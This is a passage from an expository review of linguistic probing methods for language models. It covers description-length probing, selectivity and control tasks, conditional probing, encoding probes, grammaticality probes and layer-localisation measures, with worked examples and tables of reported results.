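Selectivity can vary greatly with probe size, so researchers have to choose a size and justify it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels.

Voita and Titov (2020) treat probing as a transmission problem. A sender has the hidden states and their labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so a fair count must include the bits needed to obtain one.

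Online coding includes this cost without sending any weights:

1. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. They divide the data into blocks that end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 100%.
2. The sender transmits the first block at a flat rate of log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
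4. The sender encodes the next block using that probe's probabilities.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

With n₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | state, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where the sum covers every label after the first block.

Suppose we encode 100 binary labels in blocks that end at the 10th, 50th and 100th labels. The first block takes 10 bits. With one set of hidden states, the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on only ten examples, so the other 90 labels take 0.15 bits each and the total is 24 bits. With another set, the probe still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after ten examples and reaches 0.9 only after 50. The second block then takes 40 bits and the third takes 8, for a total of 58. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs five times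 as many examples.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and its part-of-speech control task, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo states | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, part of speech | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe predicted the random labels more accurately than the real ones, yet the random labels took 75% more bits to encode. A probe can learn real labels from a small sample because similar words share them, but it has to learn random labels one word at a time.

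A second method, variational coding, directly measures the code length of the probe's weights and prunes the probe as it trains. It gave code lengths similar to the first method's. When trained on layer 1, the pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Across ten probe designs, the part-of-speech code took 87 to 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 107 to 116 for layer 2, so layer 1 always had the shorter code. Accuracy was less reliable, since changing the random seed could put layer 2 ahead. The control codes varied much more with the probe design, from 477 to 790 kilobits at layer 1, so comparisons with the control are less stable than the part-of-speech results.

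Description length and accuracy both rank layer 1 above layer 2, while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. They disagree because selectivity subtracts accuracy on the control task. Subtracting the part-of-speech code length from the control code length also puts layer 2 ahead, with 602 kilobits to layer 1's 419. Description length and selectivity were designed to meet the same objection, but they can give opposite answers about which layer is better.

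### Description length for trained and random encoders

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random matrices in the layers above. The table shows online code lengths for some of their tasks, with the contextual results taken from layer 1.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, word vectors | Kilobits, random | Kilobits, trained |
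|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Dependency labels | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For part of speech, the accuracies differ by only 2.1 points, but the random network's code is 53% longer. In every task, the code lengths for the random network's two layers were nearly the same, while those for the trained network's layers usually differed.

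For part of speech and dependency labels, the random network still achieved much of the saving that context makes possible. Going from the word vectors to the trained layer saves 270 kilobits for part of speech, and going to the random layer saves 168. For dependency labels, the figures are 101 and 69. Just mixing in the neighbouring words seems to supply a large part of what a probe needs for these tasks. For phrase types and semantic roles, the random layer saves only about a tenth as much as the trained one. The difference arises partly because the probe in those tasks receives the vectors of every word in a phrase, so it already has some of the context.

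### Simple and powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses no information about the sentence, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They conclude that researchers should constrain the probe, but Pimentel and colleagues prefer the best probe available.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to relate the two positions by splitting a probe's cross-entropy into three terms:

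H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

As before, KL is the divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. If the labels have 3 bits of entropy, a state with 2.6 bits of information about them and a KL of 0.4 bits gives a loss of 0.8 bits, as does a state with 2.4 bits of information and a KL of 0.2 bits. Zhu and Rudzicz argue, as Hewitt and Liang had, that a low loss can therefore mean either that the representation is informative or that the probe has learned the task well.

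This doesn't quite capture the original worry, which was about the *kind* of information a probe uses. The equation has no term for that, because mutual information includes word identity.

The same split applies to control tasks. If C is the control label, the control loss minus the real loss is

H(C) − H(T) − I(C; R) + I(T; R) + KL_C − KL_T

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that C is independent of the hidden state, so I(C; R) is zero. If the two kinds of label also have equal entropy, the expression reduces to I(T; R) plus the difference between the divergences. They derive an error of the same form for the method of Pimentel and colleagues, which applies a control to the representation instead of the labels, and conclude that the two approaches are equivalent.

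But Hewitt and Liang's control labels are not independent of the hidden state. Each label is a fixed function of the word, so a state that identifies the word also determines the label, and I(C; R) is as large as it can be, at H(C). The expression then becomes

KL_C − KL_T − H(T | R)

If every layer retains the full sentence, H(T | R) is the same at all of them. Differences in selectivity between layers, measured in bits, then depend only on how well the probe fits the random labels and the real ones. Selectivity therefore measures how easily a probe can extract a property. Mutual information excludes this by design, so neither method can replace the other.

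Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment doesn't show much agreement either. They ranked over 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT by each criterion. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within a single criterion gave correlations just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. It seems more natural to conclude that all of these rankings are unstable.

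Probe size matters for some properties. In predicting dependency edges from ELMo's representations, the unconstrained probe with one hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity, the bilinear probe was more accurate, at 91.0% compared with 90.5%. A probe with two hidden layers had a selectivity of only 3.0 but reached 92.8% accuracy, so the bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of the syntactic information.

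### Selectivity for inflection and lexeme

Li and Subramani calculated selectivity for transformers by giving each word form a random class. They report values of about 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection across models and languages, and near zero for lexeme. They take this to mean that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. These are the English values for linear probes on two of the models:

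| Model | Property | First | 25% depth | Middle | 75% depth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | inflection | 0.348 | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.609 |
| BERT Base | lexeme | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | inflection | 0.041 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.474 | 0.497 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | lexeme | −0.003 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.117 |

"Near zero" is a loose description of the English lexeme results, which mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.18 above the lowest layer.

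As in ELMo, selectivity rises with depth largely because control accuracy falls. BERT's selectivity for inflection rose by 0.261 from the first depth to the last, but its accuracy rose by only 0.017, while control accuracy fell from 0.586 to 0.342. In Llama's lowest layer, the linear probe scored 0.912 on inflection and 0.871 on random labels, so its inflection accuracy is very weak evidence that the layer encodes grammar.

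The low values for lexeme result partly from the comparison itself. A control label depends only on the word form, and a lexeme label nearly does too. If a lexeme has just one form, predicting it means recalling an arbitrary label for that form, as in the control task. The tasks differ only for lexemes with several forms. *Walk* and *walked* share a lexeme label but usually get different control labels, so any similarity between their hidden states helps a probe on the lexeme task.

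If this explanation is right, lexeme selectivity should be higher in languages with more forms per lexeme. The table compares the number of forms per lexeme in each corpus with the highest selectivity listed for a linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Language | Forms per lexeme | Highest lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.113 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.131 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.145 |
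| Russian | 2.86 | 0.222 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.014 |

Five of the six languages fit the prediction. In Chinese, selectivity is zero even though lexeme accuracy reaches 0.983, because almost every lexeme has a single form and the two tasks are practically the same. The exception is Turkish, which has the smallest corpus. Its roughly 21,000 words may be too few for a linear probe to find what the forms of a lexeme share. A probe with a hidden layer did reach 0.128 on the same model.

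Near-zero selectivity therefore shows that the probe can do about as well by memorising word forms, which is the only way to do the task in Chinese. The layer may still encode information about the lexeme.

The comparison favours inflection for the opposite reason. English has eight inflection types for 11,720 forms, and many words of the same type share an ending such as *-ed*. A probe can learn this kind of pattern from some words and apply it to others, but random labels have no pattern to learn. High selectivity rules out word-by-word memorisation, but a probe that relied only on endings could also have high selectivity.

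### Test sets that reward memorising

The data can also make memorising look like grammatical knowledge. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe uses hidden states to label words, phrases or pairs of them. They found that many test items also occur in the training data, often with the same label. By their count, a rule that looks up the training label correctly labels 97% of the test items for part of speech in the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of newspaper text, but only 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

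They removed the items that this rule solves and tested pretrained and random versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the rest. The table shows results for BERT's top layer and a probe with one hidden layer. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the reported percentage drops.

| Dataset | Solved by lookup | All items: pretrained | All items: random | Remaining items: pretrained | Remaining items: random |
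|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 93.2 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Dependency edges (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90.1 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

On part of speech, the gap between the pretrained and random networks grew from 14 to 35 points after filtering. The random network lost more accuracy than the pretrained one in 11 of the 17 datasets. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the filter removes the items that suit a memorising probe. Probes on the pretrained network still labelled 84% of the remaining words correctly, which is more informative.

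For dependency edges, however, the random network lost slightly less than the pretrained one. With a linear probe, the two were almost level on the remaining items, at 63.1% and 64.5%. Repeated items therefore can't be the only reason that random networks sometimes do well.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether description length is necessary for large datasets. They cite an approximation in which a probe with p weights, trained on n examples, adds about (p/2) log n to the code length, whatever the hidden states contain. If so, this term would be the same for a pretrained and a random network, and comparing code lengths would add nothing to comparing how well the probes fit.

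The approximation doesn't match the measured codes. The smallest probe that Voita and Titov tested had about 53,500 weights, for which the approximation gives roughly 530 kilobits with 950,000 labelled words. The measured code for part of speech at ELMo's first layer was 90 kilobits, including both the labels and the bits needed to learn them. The approximation assumes far more data per weight than these experiments had.

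### Training without correct answers

The probe still learns from correct labels in all of these methods. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained versions of OLMo 2 7B on arithmetic with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right.

Two versions of the model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. One came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more specialised data. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and never ended above 14.0%, while the later one started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run. The average gains were much smaller, at 0.6 to 2.9 points for the earlier version and 4.5 to 13.7 for the later one, depending on which model had written the responses. Choosing the best run also requires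 the correct answers, so that step still needs labels.

Random rewards remove one way for a probe to learn the task. But the method updates the whole model and scores only the model's answers, so it can't show what a particular layer contains.

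## Separating a linguistic property from correlated features

Only a minority of words, such as "love" and "blind", change part of speech from one sentence to another, so a probe can tag most words correctly from their identity alone.

Suppose that 45% of the words in a text are always nouns, 45% are always verbs, and 10% are words like "love" that are nouns half the time. A probe that uses only the word's identity is right 95% of the time. If the residual stream carries word identity through twelve layers, the probe reaches 95% at all twelve, even if none of them contains information about how the sentence uses the word. Part of speech then looks redundant across the layers, even though the layers share only word identity.

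In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe on RoBERTa's embedding layer, which represents each word without information about the rest of the sentence. The probe tagged 90.8% of words correctly, compared with 97.6% for the best of the twelve contextual layers.

### Word identity at different depths

The confound can affect a layer only if that layer still encodes word identity. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map from BERT's hidden states back to the input vectors, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same sentence. This picked the right token 93% of the time at the last layer. The map trained on the last layer worked even better on most earlier layers, so a single linear probe can find word identity throughout the network. A token's own input accounted for only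 about 11% of the influence on its final state by a gradient-based measure, so a word can evidently stay easy to identify after attention has mixed in much context.

Brunner and colleagues criticise earlier studies that probed for properties of words without checking how much of the word's identity remained in the representation. Their own test of this was fairly easy, since the sentences averaged 58 tokens and the input vectors also contained the token's position. Li and Subramani's lexeme probe was right only about half the time at BERT's last layer. But a part-of-speech probe can succeed without the exact word, as long as the representation narrows it down to words that usually have the same tag.

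Words can also influence hidden states at depths where a probe identifies them less accurately. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* compared sentences with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of the words but had a different meaning. At every depth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the original sentence's hidden state was often closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's. This was most common in the middle layers, where a linear probe for token identity performed worst.

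### Conditional probing

The usual way to allow for word identity is to train one probe on the hidden state h and another on a baseline B, such as the word's embedding, and subtract:

Perf(h) − Perf(B)

where Perf is the probe's performance. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing. It penalises a layer for losing information that the baseline has, even if the layer has gained something else. They propose giving the baseline to both probes:

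Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end, and the zeros fill the space where the hidden state would be. If performance is the negative of cross-entropy, this difference estimates conditional usable information, the amount by which the layer reduces a probe's uncertainty about the label T once the probe already has the baseline:

I_V(h → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, h)

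In the invented text, the label has 1 bit of entropy. The word alone leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty, because one word in ten is equally likely to have either tag. Suppose a layer holds the correct tag for these ambiguous words and no information about the others. The layer alone leaves 0.9 bits, so baselined probing gives it a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits. The layer and the word together leave no uncertainty, so conditional probing gives a score of 0.1 bits, all the uncertainty that the word alone left.

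Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to RoBERTa, using linear probes and taking the embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives the gain over the baseline in bits, calculated from the cross-entropies they report.

| Property | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | baselined | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Part of speech | conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
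| Dependency labels | baselined | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
| Dependency labels | conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | baselined | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| Named entities | conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | baselined | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| Sentiment | conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the baselined score for part of speech falls by 0.044 bits, but the conditional score falls by only 0.007. Nearly all of the apparent decline is therefore in information that the embedding already had. The information added by context stays almost constant from layer 2 to layer 12, so controlling for the word makes part of speech look more redundant across layers. The control has less effect on the results for dependency labels, and hardly any on those for named entities or sentiment.

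Conditional probing also bears on the disagreement over ELMo, where layer 1 had higher accuracy for part of speech but layer 2 had higher selectivity. Layer 1 leads by 0.20 bits to 0.16 under baselined probing, and by a narrower 0.22 to 0.20 under conditional probing.

Conditioning on a word's own embedding does not control for information from neighbouring words. If attention copies "the" into the state of the next word, a probe can predict that the next word is probably a noun or an adjective, whether or not the model has classified it. Researchers can test for this with a different baseline, or use the previous layer as the baseline to find where a property arises.

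A conditional score can also be high for a layer that contains no information about the label. Suppose the baseline is the sum of the label and random noise, and the layer contains only that noise. A probe cannot predict the label from the layer alone, but a probe given both can subtract the noise from the baseline and recover the label perfectly.

### Comparing uses of the same word

Another way to rule out word identity is to keep the word constant. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, found 78 English word forms, such as "walk", that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in their corpus. They compared the average hidden state of each word in each class, and split it into four parts:

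average state = overall average + word part + class part + combination part

The word part is what "walk" has in common across its noun and verb uses, and the class part is what all verbs share. The combination part is the remainder, which is specific to "walk" as a verb.

In the deepest layers of six decoders, the word part made up 66% to 85% of the differences between these averages, the class part 4% to 8%, and the combination part 10% to 25%. At the embedding layer, the combination part was below 1%, as expected before the model has used any context.

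The researchers then trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses, so the probe could not rely on the word's identity. They also removed the direction along which nouns and verbs differ on average. At the deepest layer, the probes still reached 94% accuracy in Pythia 1.4B and 90% in a model of similar size trained on a small corpus of child-available language, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. For nouns used as subjects or objects, accuracy was 84% and 80%.

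The difference between a word's noun and verb uses is therefore partly specific to that word. A linear conditional probe could miss some of this word-specific difference because it adds a score based on the word to a score based on the layer, so it cannot weight the layer's features differently for each word.

Neighbouring words are a possible confound here too, since "a walk" and "to walk" differ in the preceding word as well as in part of speech. Houghton and colleagues report that context explains only a small fraction of the combination part at the deepest layer. But in a decoder, any difference between two uses of the same word can only come from the preceding words, so the category is hard to separate cleanly from the cues for it.

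### Predicting hidden states from features

The probes reached high accuracy even though the class part accounts for only 1% to 3% of all the variation among tokens. *Beyond Decodability* measures such shares of variation with an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden state from linguistic features instead of the reverse.

The probe uses ridge regression. If y is a list of a word's features and h is its hidden state, it finds the matrix W that minimises

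Σ ‖h − Wy‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples and λ penalises large weights. The score is the proportion of variance in new hidden states that the prediction fails to explain:

unexplained variance = squared error / total squared variation = 1 − R²

To measure what syntax contributes, the researchers refit the regression without the syntactic features and see how much the unexplained variance rises. They do the same for words and the other feature sets.

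Suppose that a regression on all features leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, and that this rises to 64% without syntax, 75% without lexical features and 90% without either. Syntax then explains 4 points that no other features can explain, and the lexical features explain 15. Together the two sets account for 30 points, so the remaining 11 could come from either one. If a grammatical label added no information to the regression beyond the word itself, removing it would leave the unexplained variance the same, even if an ordinary probe could predict the label well.

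For BERT, the lexical features were fastText vectors. The syntactic features were the word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the dependency tree and position in the sentence, along with the depth of the whole tree and the number of words in the sentence. At every layer, removing either set increased the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical features increased it more. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, gave similar results. *Beyond Decodability* concludes that BERT encodes syntactic information that lexical features alone cannot explain.

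This conclusion calls for caution because the "syntactic" features include word position and sentence length, which are not grammatical categories. BERT receives position as part of its input, while static word vectors contain almost no information about it. Removing the "syntactic" features could therefore increase the error even if BERT represented no grammar.

The fastText vectors are also an incomplete control for word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them with 62.8% accuracy, compared with 90.8% from RoBERTa's embeddings on different text. Part-of-speech labels may therefore give the regression information that follows from the word itself but that it could not extract from the word's vector.

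Comparing lexical and syntactic features is also difficult because larger feature sets can explain more variance, as the paper acknowledges. When the researchers compressed the lexical features from 100 numbers to 25 in a speech model, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They advise caution in ranking feature sets and put more trust in comparing the same features across models. They also concede that the results depend on which features they chose, that ridge regression can miss nonlinear relations, and that the method is observational, so it cannot show what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

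The speech results show that the two directions of probing can rank features in opposite orders. In wav2vec2, a model that processes audio, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing speaker identity from the encoding probe reduced its performance less than removing phonetic features did. Lexical and syntactic features also contributed independently in the speech models, though less than in BERT.

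### Grammaticality and probability

Researchers can also choose test data in which the linguistic property is not correlated with the other features. A language model tends to give grammatical sentences higher probabilities, so a probe that seems to detect grammaticality might be detecting probability. Some ungrammatical sentences, however, are more probable than grammatical ones. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common agreement error, but people are more likely to produce it than many long, correct sentences about unusual events.

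In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies using the hidden state of the last token, and chose the best layer for each model on held-out sentences of the same kind. The middle layers usually did best.

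They then tested the probe on sentences with human judgements. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA contains single sentences labelled for acceptability. They compared the probe with the model's average log probability per token. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, or a single value where both ends round to the same number.

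| Model | BLiMP pairs correct: probability | BLiMP pairs correct: probe | BLiMP AUC: probability | BLiMP AUC: probe | CoLA AUC: probability | CoLA AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.77–0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 |
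| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |

The advantage is largest when the sentences are not compared in pairs. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so differences in vocabulary and meaning largely cancel out and probability becomes a better guide to grammar.

But probability did better than the probe when both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe that only reproduced probability should have done about as well as probability on both kinds of test. The rank correlation between probe scores and log probability was also modest, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA.

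English vocabulary cannot explain the results either. The Gemma 2 9B probe was trained only on English, but it reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability, and 0.65 on Russian sentences, compared with 0.47.

The probe still has access to information about probability, since Wang and colleagues could predict the average log probability from the same layer's hidden state at the last token, with an R² of 0.51 to 0.68. Adding the average log probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe, perhaps because it could already extract enough of this information from the hidden state.

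A damaged sentence may also have one very surprising word among many ordinary ones, which barely affects the sentence's average word probability but could leave a clear trace in the hidden state. The probe might detect such words, and its low correlation with the average would not rule this out. Comparing the probe's output with the probability of the least likely word in each sentence would test this more directly.

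The labels are also imperfect. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, accepted about 94% of a sample of originals and 6% of the damaged copies, and some of the damage may have affected meaning more than grammar. The probe's advantage over probability also doesn't extend to every kind of error. In all six models, probability was more accurate than the probe on BLiMP pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words.

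### An Italian construction without its preposition

Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, removed a correlated word from the input itself. They studied an Italian construction that repeats a noun around a preposition, as in *porta a porta* ("door to door"), and has a meaning of its own, such as succession or contact. Other phrases, such as the football score *zero a zero*, look the same but aren't instances of the construction. The task was to tell the construction from these distractors using the hidden state at the preposition.

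A probe could succeed by learning which nouns or prepositions go with which label. To keep it from succeeding by memorising nouns, the researchers never put the same noun with the same label in both the training and the test data. If a test noun also appeared in training, it had the opposite label there, so memorising it would give the wrong answer. They also replaced the preposition with BERT's token for unknown words and probed the state at that position.

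In four models of the BERT family, the probes identified the construction with high accuracy, and those with the unknown token did about as well as those with the real preposition. A control with random labels for each noun stayed near chance. But static fastText vectors also scored well above chance, and the hidden states beat them only in the middle and later layers. When repeated nouns are avoided, a probe can use the *kind* of noun instead, such as numbers, which are typical of scores. Success in the early layers therefore does not establish that those layers represent the construction.

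The benefit of removing the preposition was clearest in a deliberately uneven training set. Of its 110 distractors, 105 contained *a* ("at" or "to") and only five contained *su* ("on"), while the real constructions were evenly divided between the two. Probes on the real preposition made more mistakes on phrases with *su*, but probes on the unknown token did not show this bias.

In another version, the training distractors only looked like the construction, and the test set also included related constructions such as *da agenzia ad agenzia* ("from agency to agency"). The probes often classified these as the target construction. They may have learned to distinguish constructions in general from accidental repetitions, rather than to identify the target construction.

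In a second experiment, the probe had to distinguish three meanings. One of them, accumulation, always occurred with a plural noun and the preposition *su*, so both grammatical number and the preposition were clues. A fastText baseline that included the noun's ending did at least as well as the hidden states in all but the highest layers.

In a stricter test, Gorzoni and colleagues trained probes on phrases with *a* and *su* and tested them on 100 phrases with *per* ("by") and *dopo* ("after"). When the unknown token replaced the preposition, accuracy rose to about 90% in the final layers, while both fastText baselines dropped. With the real preposition, the probes were close to the baselines in the lowest layers and improved sharply between layers 4 and 8. This fits the idea that later layers represent the meaning more independently of the preposition.

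However, all 100 test phrases had the same correct answer, succession, so a probe biased toward succession on unfamiliar phrases would also score well. Italian has a similar construction with *contro* ("against") that expresses contact, and including it in the test would have shown whether the probe could distinguish the two meanings.

Replacing the preposition with an unknown token does not necessarily remove all information about it from the model. BERT is trained to predict missing words from their context, so its state at the unknown token may contain a good guess at the original preposition. The nouns and the rest of the sentence also remain in the input. Gorzoni and colleagues limit their conclusions to this family of constructions and to encoders, and note that they did not test whether the models use the information when making predictions.

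## Finding the layer where a property arises

Traditional language software analyses text in a fixed order, starting with parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, and later doing tasks such as linking expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). In 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reported that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. The researchers probed BERT Large, which has 24 layers, on eight tasks. They placed part of speech lowest, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. They did not regard the order as strict, because the model sometimes seemed to revise a low-level decision using higher-level information.

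Probes can detect many of these properties at almost any depth, so the study used two other measures, the centre of gravity and the expected layer, to give each property a position.

### Centre of gravity and expected layer

The centre of gravity comes from a single probe that receives a weighted sum of all the layers:

mixed state = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Training adjusts the probe, the scale γ and the mixing weights s, which are positive and sum to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

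centre of gravity = Σ l · sₗ

If half the weight goes to layer 2 and half to layer 6, for example, the centre of gravity is 4.

The expected layer comes from a series of probes. The first receives only the embedding layer, the next a mix of layers 0 and 1, the next a mix of layers 0 to 2, and so on. If Δₗ is the change in score when layer l joins the mix, then

expected layer = Σ l · Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

An invented model with four layers shows the calculation:

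| Layers in the mix | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 85 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Gain | | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Accuracy first reaches its peak at layer 3. But the expected layer is (1 × 25 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0)/35 = 46/35, or about 1.3, because most of the improvement comes at layer 1.

Redundancy makes the best layer a poor guide to where a property arises. If later layers carry the property forward, accuracy levels off and tiny differences decide which layer scores highest. Suppose the invented model had eight more layers and the last one raised accuracy from 95% to 95.1%. The best layer would jump from 3 to 12, but the expected layer would still be 1.3. Real curves can be nearly as flat. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) cite BERT results in which accuracy on a sentence's tense differs by only 0.3 percentage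 points between layers 6 and 11.

Redundancy also makes mixing weights hard to interpret. If two layers had identical hidden states, training could move weight from one to the other without changing the probe's input, yet the centre of gravity would change. And because each layer adds to the residual stream, a weight on a late layer also brings in the earlier updates. If hₗ = h₀ + f₁ + … + fₗ, the mixed state, leaving out γ, is

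h₀ + (s₁ + … + s_L)f₁ + (s₂ + … + s_L)f₂ + … + s_L f_L

With equal weights on layers 0 to 4, layer 1's update has a weight of 0.8 in the mix and layer 4's has a weight of 0.2. Putting all the weight on layer 4 would make the centre of gravity 4, but the probe would still receive layer 1's update in full. In BERT this holds only approximately, because the model rescales the sum at every step.

### Different models, different depths

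Mixing weights also depend on the length of the hidden states. A layer whose vectors are a tenth as long as another's needs ten times the weight to contribute equally. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, compared vector lengths in BERT and XLNet. In BERT they were fairly even across layers, but in XLNet the embedding layer's vectors were far shorter than the rest. Other researchers had found a large mixing weight on that layer and concluded that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weight may only compensate for the short vectors. Scaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them reduces the problem.

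They instead probed each layer separately and measured description length, which they report as compression. Compression is the number of bits needed to send the labels when every label takes the same number of bits, divided by the number needed with the probe's help. A score of 1 means the probe saves no bits, and higher scores are better. They compared BERT and XLNet with ELECTRA, an encoder that learns to spot words that a smaller model has replaced. The table shows their scores for dependency labels, with centres of gravity calculated from the scores of all 13 layers rather than from mixing weights.

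| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 5.99 | 10.75 | 15.25 (layer 8) | 11.06 | 6.5 |
| XLNet Base | 5.01 | 13.18 | 14.13 (layer 6) | 7.26 | 6.1 |
| ELECTRA Base | 6.35 | 10.97 | 16.15 (layer 8) | 13.62 | 6.7 |

By layer 3, XLNet had made about 90% of its total improvement, while BERT and ELECTRA had made about half of theirs. Fayyaz and colleagues found the same general pattern across five tasks, with linguistic knowledge concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper ones in ELECTRA. They suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some of this knowledge near the top because their last layers have to recover the identity of input words. ELECTRA's last layers have to predict whether a word fits its context, which may require more of that knowledge.

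These centres of gravity are weak evidence of where the information arises. If all 13 layers scored the same, the centre of gravity would be 6, so a property that is equally readable at every layer ends up in the middle. Losses near the top also lower it. ELECTRA has a later centre of gravity than BERT for dependency labels, but both peak at layer 8, and the main difference is how much each loses afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned XLNet on MNLI, its compression for dependency labels at layer 12 fell from 7.26 to 3.08, and its centre of gravity moved from 6.1 to 5.8. XLNet hadn't begun to represent the labels earlier, since its score at layer 3 also fell slightly, to 12.44.

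### Does the pipeline order hold?

Niu and colleagues tested how closely the two original measures follow the pipeline order across the eight tasks. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with that order (r = 0.32), and with eight tasks a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The expected layer correlated strongly with it (r = 0.93).

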